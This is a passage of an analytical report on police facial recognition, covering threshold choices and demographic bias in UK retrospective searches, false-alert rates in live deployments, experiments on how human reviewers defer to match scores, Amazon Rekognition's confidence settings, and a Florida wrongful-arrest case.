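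Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) refused to reveal which threshold the police use. But the Home Office says the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of mated searches at the operational setting. On the laboratory's figures, a rate that high requires a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, which gives an FPIR of at least 2.7%.

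The real database is also about a hundred times as large as the test gallery. If all comparisons were independent, an FPIR of 2.7% in the test would become about 94% with 19 million pictures, and 0.2% would become about 19%. These figures are probably too high, because a few probes may cause most of the false matches. Even so, the 2.7% from the test is not a sound estimate of the false positive rate of a national search.

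### Differences between groups

At a threshold of 0.8, the FPIR was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Nearly all the false positives for Black volunteers came from searches for women, who had a rate of 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

These errors put people in the gallery at risk, not the unknown person in the probe, because a false match can make a suspect of whoever the search returns. The National Physical Laboratory notes that most of the people returned belong to the same group as the person in the probe.

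Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women "at certain settings". That ratio depends heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, White women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 12 |
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 5 |

As the threshold falls, the ratio shrinks but the gap grows from about 10 to 57 percentage points. Someone who judged fairness by the ratio alone would prefer the setting with the most false positives.

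The ratio of 100 is also imprecise. The standard error of the rate for White volunteers is as large as the rate itself, as happens when a single volunteer accounts for all the false positives. One more or one fewer such volunteer would change the ratio greatly. It is much more certain that the gap is large, since the 9.9% rate for Black women has a standard error of only 2.6 percentage points.

At a stricter threshold of 0.9, the system produced no false positives in any group, but it missed people in some groups more often than in others. It failed to return 13.1% of Black volunteers, 8.7% of White volunteers and 2.1% of Asian volunteers.

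### Volunteers' photographs and camera stills

Every picture in the test had to be in focus, with the whole face visible and the eyes open. If a smartphone picture came out blurred, the photographer took another. All the pictures had about 200 pixels between the eyes, and people could turn their heads freely only in the selfies. However, most pictures had uneven lighting, and people could wear hats or sunglasses in the informal ones. The volunteers' gallery portraits came from the same 2022 collection as the probes, so the mated searches did not test the effect of ageing.

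Police probe images, which may come from CCTV or a doorbell camera, don't have to meet these conditions. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, examined retrospective searches in 2026. Citing the Guardian, Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces.

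Even in the laboratory, the software in some searches falsely recognised a small face in the background instead of the volunteer's. The testers re-examined 28 probes with odd results and could mark the position of the eyes by hand before searching again. They could tell that a result was odd because they knew who should have been in each picture, but a police operator with an unknown suspect can't check results this way.

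The Home Office says the testing aimed to show how the algorithm performs "in operational environments". The laboratory calls its work a technology evaluation, meaning a test on stored images. It warns, as it did for Idemia's algorithm, that the threshold may need to change with image quality. In the experiments with degraded mugshots, blur and low resolution mostly lowered the mated scores. If doorbell pictures also lower them, the real TPIR at 0.8 could be far below 99%, but nobody can calculate how far from the volunteers' pictures alone.

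### Who the police search for

The laboratory measured the effect of one kind of dataset shift, a change in the mix of people in the probes. When it gave each combination of sex and ethnic group equal weight, a non-mated search at a threshold of 0.7 had a 0.34 chance of returning at least one candidate. The chance fell to 0.15 when the laboratory reweighted the probes to match the population of England and Wales, and to 0.13 when it used police arrest numbers instead.

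The algorithm and threshold stayed the same. Weighting by arrests lowered the average because White men make up 69% of those arrests, and searches for them had an FPIR of only 8.4% at this threshold. The remaining errors were still unevenly distributed. With the arrest weights, Asian men were 7% of the people arrested but 27% of the false top candidates, while White men were 29% of the false top candidates.

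The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the mix of probes can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. However, it reweighted only the probes and kept a gallery with equal numbers from each group. A gallery of people the police have arrested would presumably contain many more White men, and therefore many more lookalikes for a White man.

Suppose the 180,000 gallery pictures also followed arrest numbers, and that people falsely match only members of their own group. A rough calculation with the formula for mixed galleries then gives White men an FPIR of about 30% at a threshold of 0.7, up from 8.4%, and Black women about 7%, down from 71.6%. The overall chance of a non-empty list becomes about 25%, nearly twice the laboratory's 13%. The algorithm would be no fairer, because it would still confuse any given pair of Black women more often than any given pair of White men.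 The overall rate and the gap between groups therefore depend on who is in the gallery as well as on the algorithm.

Police procedure can also change who appears in the searches. Metropolitan Police staff told auditors that they search the national database only if the force's own system returns no match, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. Suppose 60 of every 100 people sought are in the national database, and the force's own system finds 40 of those 60 first. The other 60 searches go on to the national database, but only 20 of them are for people in it, a third instead of 60%. Those 20 people may also have worse pictures, since the first system failed to find them.

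### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the Cognitec algorithm's bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the laboratory's results. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned potential matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the order the following month. The inspectorate's dates differ slightly. In its account, which Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises, the NPCC told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month.

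The forces argued that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". The Home Office defends the system by saying that trained operators and then an investigating officer review every potential match, so a false candidate on a list isn't an accusation. This defence has some merit. Investigators elsewhere often search with no threshold at all, and in the laboratory's test the right person, if enrolled, was almost always at the top of the list. In that case, a high threshold would withhold useful leads that a careful reviewer could confirm.

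Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The argument from human review also depends on reviewers being reliable, but the false candidates they see are the closest lookalikes in a gallery of millions. Inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it, and that roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure whether a match meets the legal standard for evidence of identification.

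The fall from 56% to 14% has two possible explanations, so it doesn't settle the argument. The first is that most of the lost leads were wrong. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.9 and the algorithm had the same TPIR on police probes as on the volunteers' pictures, 91.9%. It could then produce leads in 14% of searches only if no more than about 15% of the people sought were in the database. Of every 100 searches at the old threshold, 56 produced leads, but only about 15 of those could have included the right person. The other 41 would have returned only strangers.

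The second explanation is that police probes get lower scores than the volunteers' pictures did, so the higher threshold removed many correct candidates along with the false ones. Biometric Update's summary of the inspection reports that false positives and successful matches both fell, but doesn't give the size of either drop. If the first explanation is mostly right, the leads the forces wanted back were largely false, whereas if the second is, the threshold was too strict for their images. The forces could have found out by taking a sample of the probes that no longer produced a lead and using other evidence to check who was in them. But inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to evaluate what facial recognition contributed to their investigations.

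The delay in disclosing the bias caused a separate dispute. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, which she called disappointing. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. A year later, the inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

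### The replacement and other police systems

The Home Office has chosen an Idemia algorithm, MBSS, to replace Cognitec's. In the laboratory's very similar test of Idemia's algorithm, it had a threshold at which it made no errors, while Cognitec's missed 8% of enrolled people at the threshold where its false positives disappeared. Idemia's algorithm is clearly better on pictures like these.

The change has taken longer than the government first suggested. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational testing early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that the algorithm should be in operation that year. In November 2026 the government planned to make it available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The inspectors recommended a deadline of December 2027 for the new national system.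 In response to their report, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that the police were still searching with the old algorithm at biased settings.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the operational settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence and "other available sources", and that the police can change them after monitoring the service in use. This monitoring is essential because a threshold that makes no errors on sharp pictures could still miss many people on blurred ones, which could bring back the pressure to lower it.

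The laboratory has also tested algorithms that police use with live cameras. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) covers NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan and South Wales forces use. It reports no statistically significant differences between groups at some live settings, and no variation between groups in retrospective searches or in searches with pictures that officers take in the street. The laboratory tested Corsight's Apollo 4 at thresholds of 63, 55 and 50, with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 pictures. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that differences between groups were not statistically significant at 55 and 63, but the summary gives no such result for 50.

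A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In the Cognitec test at a threshold of 0.85, the FPIR was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, but the laboratory considered the differences at that threshold too small to assess as significant. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. A strict threshold produces few false positives, which is good for people in the gallery but leaves little data for comparing groups. The absence of a significant difference may therefore reflect a fair algorithm or a lack of data.

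### False alerts per face and per alert

Live deployments scan enough people to measure an error that happens to one passer-by in several hundred thousand, which a test with 401 volunteers can't do. Officers approach some of the people who set off an alert, and the force counts how many alerts were wrong.

The Western Australia Police Force ran a trial using NEC's algorithm from June to October 2026. At an interim count, eight of 209 alerts were incorrect, from more than 905,000 scans. In the final count, on the force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page, nine of 292 were incorrect, from 1,380,882 scans. The British Transport Police, who also use NEC's algorithm, scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026. They got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The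 table compares these trials with the Metropolitan Police's figures for 2024–25. The Metropolitan Police's total of about three million faces is inferred from its published false positive rate.

| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | about 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
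| British Transport Police | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | under 0.0002% | 100% |

The British Transport Police have the lowest rate of false alerts per face scanned, but also the highest share of alerts that were false, at 100%. Both figures are correct because they have different denominators. The 100% comes from a single false alert, so it is a very poor guide to the next deployment.

The share of false alerts depends on how many wanted people walk past. The Metropolitan Police got a true alert for about one face in 1,600. At that rate, the railway trial would have produced about 300 true alerts, and its single false alert would have been a tiny share of the total. Alert rates also differ between places in the same trial. At the Perth Royal Show, Western Australia's cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced one alert per 15,000, compared with one per 4,200 elsewhere. This is the prior probability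 shift from the earlier Bayes calculation, in a crowd instead of a database. If false alerts per face stay the same, an alert at a family event is less likely to be correct than one in a street where the police expect to find wanted people.

The Western Australia Police Force publishes the 0.00065% rate beside its count of nine incorrect alerts and says the rate reflects high accuracy. It doesn't publish the 3.1% rate, though readers can calculate it from the same page. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* argues that police should report both rates, along with the interventions that follow and any serious errors discovered later.

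There are too few false alerts to compare forces closely. Western Australia's rate per face is about twice London's, but the rates are based on only nine and ten false alerts, so chance could explain the difference. Watchlist size and threshold also affect the rate. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives a threshold of 0.64 for the January deployments, whereas POST gives 0.6 for the 2024–25 figures. The higher threshold alone might explain any fall in false alerts between those periods.

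Eight of the ten people whom London's cameras falsely matched in 2024–25 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force's log doesn't include the ethnicity of passers-by, so one can't calculate a false alert rate for each group. If two in five passers-by had been Black and everyone had faced the same risk of a false match, the chance of eight or more of the ten being Black would have been about 1 in 80. Possible reasons include a watchlist with more Black people on it and a higher rate of false matches between Black people, but the published counts aren't enough to distinguish between them.

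Western Australia's police force cites tests of the algorithm by the National Physical Laboratory and NIST as evidence of its accuracy, and rightly adds that the results came from controlled environments. The laboratory's main groups were Asian, Black and White people, as defined by London police codes, so its tests provide no separate error rate for Aboriginal Australians. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police acted on local concerns, pausing its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks.

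### What the live counts leave out

None of these counts includes the wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise. A system can therefore have few false alerts simply because it rarely produces any alerts. The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 true alerts don't show whether the cameras missed ten wanted people or two thousand. The railway trial may have produced no true alerts because no one on the watchlist passed, or because the system missed those who did.

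The low number of false alerts gives some reason to suspect that misses are common. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists in January 2026 had about 16,800 pictures. If those of 2024–25 were similar, scanning three million faces involved about 50 billion comparisons, and ten false alerts would be a false match rate of about one in five billion. NIST's visa tests use one in a million. The much lower police rate suggests a very strict threshold, video images that rarely score highly against anyone, or both, and each would also increase misses. The laboratory's tests of live systems measure TPIR using volunteers who are on a watchlist. A force could do the same with its own cameras by adding some of its staff to a watchlist and asking them to walk past.

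Some of the alerts counted as true are also uncertain. The Metropolitan Police's log separates "true alerts confirmed" from "true alerts unconfirmed". For Hammersmith on January 8, it lists seven confirmed alerts and one unconfirmed, with a false alert rate of 0%. The Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) uses the same columns. For the city centre on December 12, 2025, it lists 15 alerts, two of them unconfirmed, and a false alert rate of zero. If both unconfirmed alerts were wrong, the false share was 13%. The published rate is a lower limit on the false share, and counting a year's unconfirmed alerts as false would give an upper limit.

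The number of faces is also an estimate, and the Metropolitan Police label it as one in the column heading of their log. For 2025, a motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives more than three million faces and 12 false alerts, while Biometric Update reports 4.2 million faces. The difference barely affects the conclusion that false alerts per face are rare. The share of alerts that are false doesn't depend on the number of faces, which is another reason to publish that share.

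Despite these gaps, live deployments produce better evidence than retrospective searches. An officer who stops someone after an alert can usually find out within minutes whether the system was right. A detective who follows a false candidate from a doorbell picture may not find out for weeks, or ever, and an operator may reject a candidate who was the right person. British forces make more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, and national rules require them to audit at least 1% of the records. According to inspectorate figures in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces had audited the required number and ten had audited more, while seven had appointed no auditor and 22 had sent in incomplete information or none.

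## Experiments on how people use match results

The Home Office relies on trained operators to catch false candidates from the Police National Database. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by giving them candidate lists or decisions from facial recognition software and counting how often they correct its mistakes. Reviewers may accept a wrong match because they defer to the software's decision (automation bias), because a high score pulls their judgement towards it (anchoring), or because the two faces look alike.

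### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) was the first published test of people working with candidate lists from an operational system. The researchers used Australian passport photographs and an earlier version of the Cognitec software that British police use. For each applicant, the software found the eight most similar people in a database of over a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked candidate with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant wasn't there.

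| Participants | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, more than the students or the reviewing officers. Officers with more years in the job were no more accurate. An earlier study, *Passport officers' errors in face matching* (White, Kemp and Jenkins, 2014), also found that officers were no better than students. When the officers in that study compared photographs with people standing in front of them, they accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs.

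The older photographs explain some of the errors, because people age, but ageing can't explain why participants so often picked someone from a list that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the search, which had selected the eight closest lookalikes from a million people. In an earlier experiment, people made errors on about 30% of ten-face line-ups, for which researchers had chosen the faces from a much smaller collection.

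The difficulty should grow with the gallery, because larger galleries tend to contain closer lookalikes. Faces that an algorithm scores as similar also tend to look similar to people. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, found that people were less accurate on pairs of photos of different people when a neural network scored the pair as more similar, though the correlation was only −0.27. White and colleagues' participants also did slightly worse with White applicants (48.1% correct) than with others (52.3%), possibly because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are White, which gave the software more potential lookalikes to choose from.

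Blur makes the reviewer's task harder by removing small details, such as a mole or the shape of an ear, that could rule a candidate out. It also tends to lower mated scores (those between two photos of the same person) the most, so the right person may drop off the list and leave only lookalikes. None of these experiments varied both blur and gallery size with human reviewers, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

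Longer candidate lists include the right person more often but give the reviewer more strangers to reject. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the list grew. The researcher Clare Garvie reported that the New York police system returned 200 or more candidates, in a declaration for defence lawyers published by the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2019).

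### Following the software's decision

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how a match decision alone affects people's judgments. They showed 343 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or to another human. Each pair had the label "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the rest, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

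| Label | Mated pairs accepted | Non-mated pairs accepted | Sensitivity, $d'$ | Criterion, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell mated pairs from non-mated ones from how much resemblance they require before saying "same". If $H$ is the share of mated pairs accepted, $F$ the share of non-mated pairs accepted, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, then

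$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)].$$

The labels had no clear effect on sensitivity (how well people could distinguish the faces), but they changed the criterion. After reading "same person", people required less resemblance to judge that two faces matched. The human and computer labels had almost equal effects, although more volunteers distrusted identifications by other people than by a computer. Apparent automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to defer to an earlier decision.

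A reviewer's agreement is also weaker evidence when the reviewer has already seen the label. Volunteers accepted mated pairs 3.7 times as often as non-mated ones when there was no label, and 2.9 times as often when the label said "same." A detective who counts the software's match and the reviewer's confirmation as two independent findings therefore overestimates the strength of the evidence.

An algorithm's decisions are usually informative, so ignoring them is also a mistake. Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments in which participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then 84 with advice from a simulated system. In the first, the system was right on 97.6% of pairs, and the researchers told participants so. With its advice, participants' accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5%, still far below the system's. They would have scored about 87% by tossing a coin to choose between their own answer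 and the system's. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, later compared the same data with several statistical models of collaboration.

Participants overruled many of the system's correct decisions but also accepted wrong ones. When the system wrongly labeled pairs of different people "same", participants' accuracy on those pairs was about 15 percentage points lower than without the system's help. In another experiment, the system made its mistakes on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Accuracy on those pairs also fell, so reviewers can miss even mistakes that are obvious to most people.

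Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people answer once on their own and again after seeing the advice of a system that was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. People who had been guessing switched to the system's answer in 30% of trials when it was right and in 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been "definitely" sure switched in 6.7% of trials, whether the system was right or wrong. These shares include trials in which the person already agreed with the system, so they only roughly measure how often people followed its advice, but they give little sign that people could tell good advice from bad. The faces were no longer on the screen when people answered again, so they couldn't take another look, as a police reviewer could.

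A system's stated accuracy affects how much its errors mislead people. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 94 students advice from a real network that was right on about 93% of pairs. The researchers described the network as 95% accurate in one block of trials, 70% accurate in another and of unknown accuracy in a third. The odds of a correct answer were about a seventh as high with wrong advice as with right advice under the 95% description, and about a quarter as high under the 70% description. Some of the drop occurred because the network's errors were on harder pairs, but the same pairs appeared under each description, so their difficulty doesn't explain why the drop was larger under the 95% description. An accuracy figure measured on good photographs could therefore make reviewers less likely to catch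 the algorithm's errors on poor ones.

Carragher and Hancock's results are more reassuring about plainly bad systems. When the simulated system was right on only 55% of pairs, participants did about as well as they had alone, even if the researchers had told them only that it would be right on "most" trials. They apparently noticed that its advice was poor. But a system affected by dataset shift may be excellent on most images and poor on an unusual kind, and that weakness is harder to notice. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants saw only correct advice for a while and received feedback on their answers. These participants then relied on the system more and made more errors when it was wrong.

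### Does the displayed percentage matter?

Garvie's declaration describes some US police systems that show the match score as a percentage, such as "Match 96.03%", some that show it as a whole number out of an unknown total, and some that show no score. Experimental evidence on whether seeing a percentage influences reviewers is mixed.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a surveillance image from a real investigation beside three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point similarity scale, participants gave an average rating of 4.21 to the face labeled 98, 3.58 to the face labeled 90 and 3.20 to the face labeled 84. The scores explained about 10% of the relevant variation in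 the ratings (partial eta squared 0.10).

The scores did not affect whom participants accused. Of the 110 people who chose a candidate, 34.5% chose the one scored 98, 31.8% the one scored 90 and 33.6% the one scored 84. About 74% of participants identified an innocent person, although "none of them" was an option. In a second task with biographical details instead of scores, 51% of those who chose someone picked the candidate with convictions for similar crimes, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

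The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the score from the effect of position, because the candidate with a score of 98 always came first. Position can matter on its own. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was listed first and more often declared it a match.

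In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) used lists of 50 faces, modelled on the Italian police system, which always returns 50 candidates with similarity percentages. They divided 180 untrained people among three layouts and three ways of handling the percentages. Averaged over the layouts, people gave correct answers for 64% of lists without percentages, 58% with them, and 59% when they were shown the percentages but told to ignore them. These differences were not statistically significant. Layout had a significant effect, and people did better when they saw the faces in a grid than one at a time or in fours.

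This is evidence against a large effect of percentages, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, because each combination of layout and percentages had only 20 participants. When faces appeared one at a time and the target was absent, people wrongly picked someone from 24% of lists without percentages, 44% with percentages, and 52% with percentages and an instruction to ignore them. The test for whether the effect of percentages depended on layout fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). These results provide no evidence that telling operators to ignore the percentages is a reliable safeguard.

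Carragher and Hancock also found that adding a similarity score to the system's decision didn't significantly change accuracy. Similarity scores may even be less harmful than only "same" or "different". Kokje and colleagues report that Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found more bias with these two-way decisions than with similarity ratings. The clearest danger of a displayed percentage may therefore be in how agencies and officers interpret it, which these experiments didn't test.

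### Amazon's 80% and 99%

The meaning of a score from Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, depends on the user. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to search 25,000 arrest photographs for the 535 members of Congress. According to the Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021), the ACLU set the "confidence level" at 80%, and the search falsely matched 28 members.

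All 28 matches were wrong, though an officer might think a match at 80% has an 80% chance of being right. The people searched for were presumably not in the database (non-mated searches), so almost any match had to be false. The 28 matches came from about 13.4 million comparisons, a false match rate (FMR) of roughly one in 480,000, and about 5% of the searches returned a match. An officer could not have worked out any of these rates from the 80% figure.

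The Security Industry Association, which represents companies in the field, objects that 80% is a low threshold that returns more candidates with weaker scores for a human to review. Amazon responded that it recommended 99% for police work. It searched for members of Congress in a collection of more than 850,000 faces at that threshold and reported no false matches. The two results are compatible because the thresholds differed, but Amazon's test doesn't measure how many people a search at 99% would miss, particularly with poor probe images. Zero false matches in about 535 searches is also consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%.

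Amazon's advice protected people only if police followed it, and in January 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. The office used the search as an investigative tool to produce candidates for a person to review. The industry's defence of the 80% setting also relies on human review, but the passport and candidate-list experiments give reason to doubt how well that review works.

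In June 2020, Amazon banned police from using Rekognition's face comparison for a year, and in May 2021 it extended the ban until further notice. The ban covers criminal investigations but not searches for missing people or the product's other functions. In January 2024, a US Justice Department inventory listed an early-stage FBI project using Rekognition to find items such as weapons in images and video. The ban didn't set a rule for the thresholds or displays of competing products.

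### When people and algorithms do better together

The seven facial examiners in White and colleagues' study were about 21 percentage points more accurate than the other passport staff. They picked the wrong person less often but overlooked the right person just as often. That difference is valuable for the police, but the examiners still got about three lists in ten wrong.

It isn't clear how to produce more people like the examiners. They had more training than the reviewing officers, but they may also have had more natural ability or learned from feedback and from working together. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* (2026) reports that courses lasting hours or days improve face matching by around 6% or not at all. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government audit that found only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it. White and colleagues suggest that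 selecting staff by testing their ability may be more effective than a short course. Combining several decisions by the same person about the same faces also improves accuracy.

Carragher and Hancock describe earlier research in which a weighted average of independent human and algorithm judgements was more accurate than either alone. Under ideal conditions, if a reviewer has sensitivity $d'_h$, an algorithm has $d'_a$, and their errors are independent, the best combination has

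$$d'_{team}=\sqrt{d_h'^2+d_a'^2}.$$

In one of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people working alone had a sensitivity of 1.70 and the system had 2.93. An ideal combination of the two would have had 3.39, which corresponds to about 95% accuracy. The system alone was right on 92.9% of pairs, so the potential gain was fairly small. Letting people make the final decision after seeing the system's lowered accuracy to 84.0%.

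Combining the reviewer's and the algorithm's judgements produces this gain only if the reviewer judges the faces before seeing the algorithm's answer and the two make somewhat different mistakes. The method of combining them must also not depend on the reviewer's impression. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, reviewers recorded an independent first answer but also gave the final one, and accuracy again stayed below the system's. Averages do hide some individual successes. In the "unknown accuracy" block, 40 of Kokje and colleagues' 94 students were more accurate than the network while using its advice. But 30 were more accurate than the network in the block without any advice, so many of these successes reflect the students' own ability.

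Dataset shift can undo the benefit of combining a reviewer's judgment with an algorithm's, because the best combination weights each by its sensitivity. Suppose the weights come from a test in which the reviewer had a sensitivity of 1.70 and the algorithm 2.93, but the algorithm's sensitivity falls to 1.00 on a police force's blurred images. With the old weights, the combination would have a sensitivity of about 1.72, hardly better than the reviewer alone. Weights based on the new sensitivities would raise it to 1.97. Blur would probably make the reviewer less accurate too.

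A simpler precaution is to shuffle the candidates and hide their scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this, along with a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer. They also suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, such as someone who had died before the crime, to reveal some mistakes. These measures reduce bias from the display, but they don't make a close lookalike easier to reject.

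### How far the results apply to police work

Most participants were students or paid volunteers. This matters less for basic ability than one might expect, since passport officers who review matches did no better than untrained people. Professionals can also be biased, as the fingerprint study shows. But Stewart and Kukucka cite evidence that professional facial examiners are more cautious than novices, so the 74% who accused an innocent person can't be used as an estimate for a police unit. That figure also came from a single surveillance image with three candidates, and only 14% of participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check.

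Researchers usually include the right person in half of the trials, because this measures both kinds of error efficiently. In many real searches, the right person is present much less often. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. Carragher and Hancock report that students in White and colleagues' first experiment found the right person in about 45% of the lists that included one and correctly rejected about 45% of the lists that did not. If the students behaved the same way when only one list in 400 included the right person, about two in every thousand people they picked would be correct.

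People probably judge face pairs differently when either matches or mismatches are rare. Reviewers who rarely see a match may stop expecting one, which would reduce false accusations but cause more misses. At a border, impostors are rare, and the danger is that staff come to accept everybody. Mueller and colleagues found that automated face recognition helped people spot rare mismatches, though it could also bias them. The effect of an automated aid therefore depends partly on which kind of pair is rare.

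Participants also faced no consequences for a mistake. A detective may take more care because someone could be arrested, and can spend days on a comparison and look for other evidence. But a detective may also be under pressure to solve the case and may know about a candidate's criminal record. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, knowing about a criminal record biased choices more than the scores did. Laboratory experiments can't show which influence is stronger. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the candidate lists that staff ordinarily review, to measure how often reviewers miss them under normal working conditions.

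## What police records and wrongful arrests show

US police forces have sometimes run facial recognition searches with pictures of people they knew were not the suspect. *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a 2019 review from the Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology, reports that when a blurred or flawed photograph produced no good leads, New York analysts searched with a picture of a celebrity who they thought looked like the suspect. They used the actor Woody Harrelson for one suspect and a New York Knicks basketball player for a man wanted for assault. Analysts also submitted forensic sketches, which fail in the vast majority of searches. Harper's Magazine's *Readings* (2019) published examples of how New York officers edited suspects' photographs before searching.

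A quality check that rejects blurred probes would pass a celebrity portrait, which is sharp and well lit but shows the wrong person. The system can then find the suspect only by making a false match. With a sketch or an edited face, part of what the network encodes comes from the artist or editor. The Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology points out that anyone who fills in missing parts of a face is guessing, and that the software can't correct a wrong guess. NIST and the National Physical Laboratory measured error rates on ordinary photographs of known people, so those rates don't apply to searches with these images.

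US rules have tightened since 2019. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Florida, counts at least twenty jurisdictions that have banned police use of facial recognition, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont. Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict it. Detroit and Indiana prohibit police from arresting someone based only on a search result followed by a photo line-up, but that rule doesn't restrict which pictures police can submit for a search. Maryland passed its law in 2024, and the ACLU of Maryland objects that the state still doesn't specify what further investigation must follow a match.

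### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. The ACLU's complaint on his behalf quotes police records, but it is one side's account, and some of it is inference.

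An officer had used his phone to photograph a computer monitor showing the restaurant's surveillance footage, and the probe was probably one of these photographs. The complaint alleges that the lead investigator sent the photographs to nearby agencies instead of exporting frames from the video. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera, and the resolution was low.

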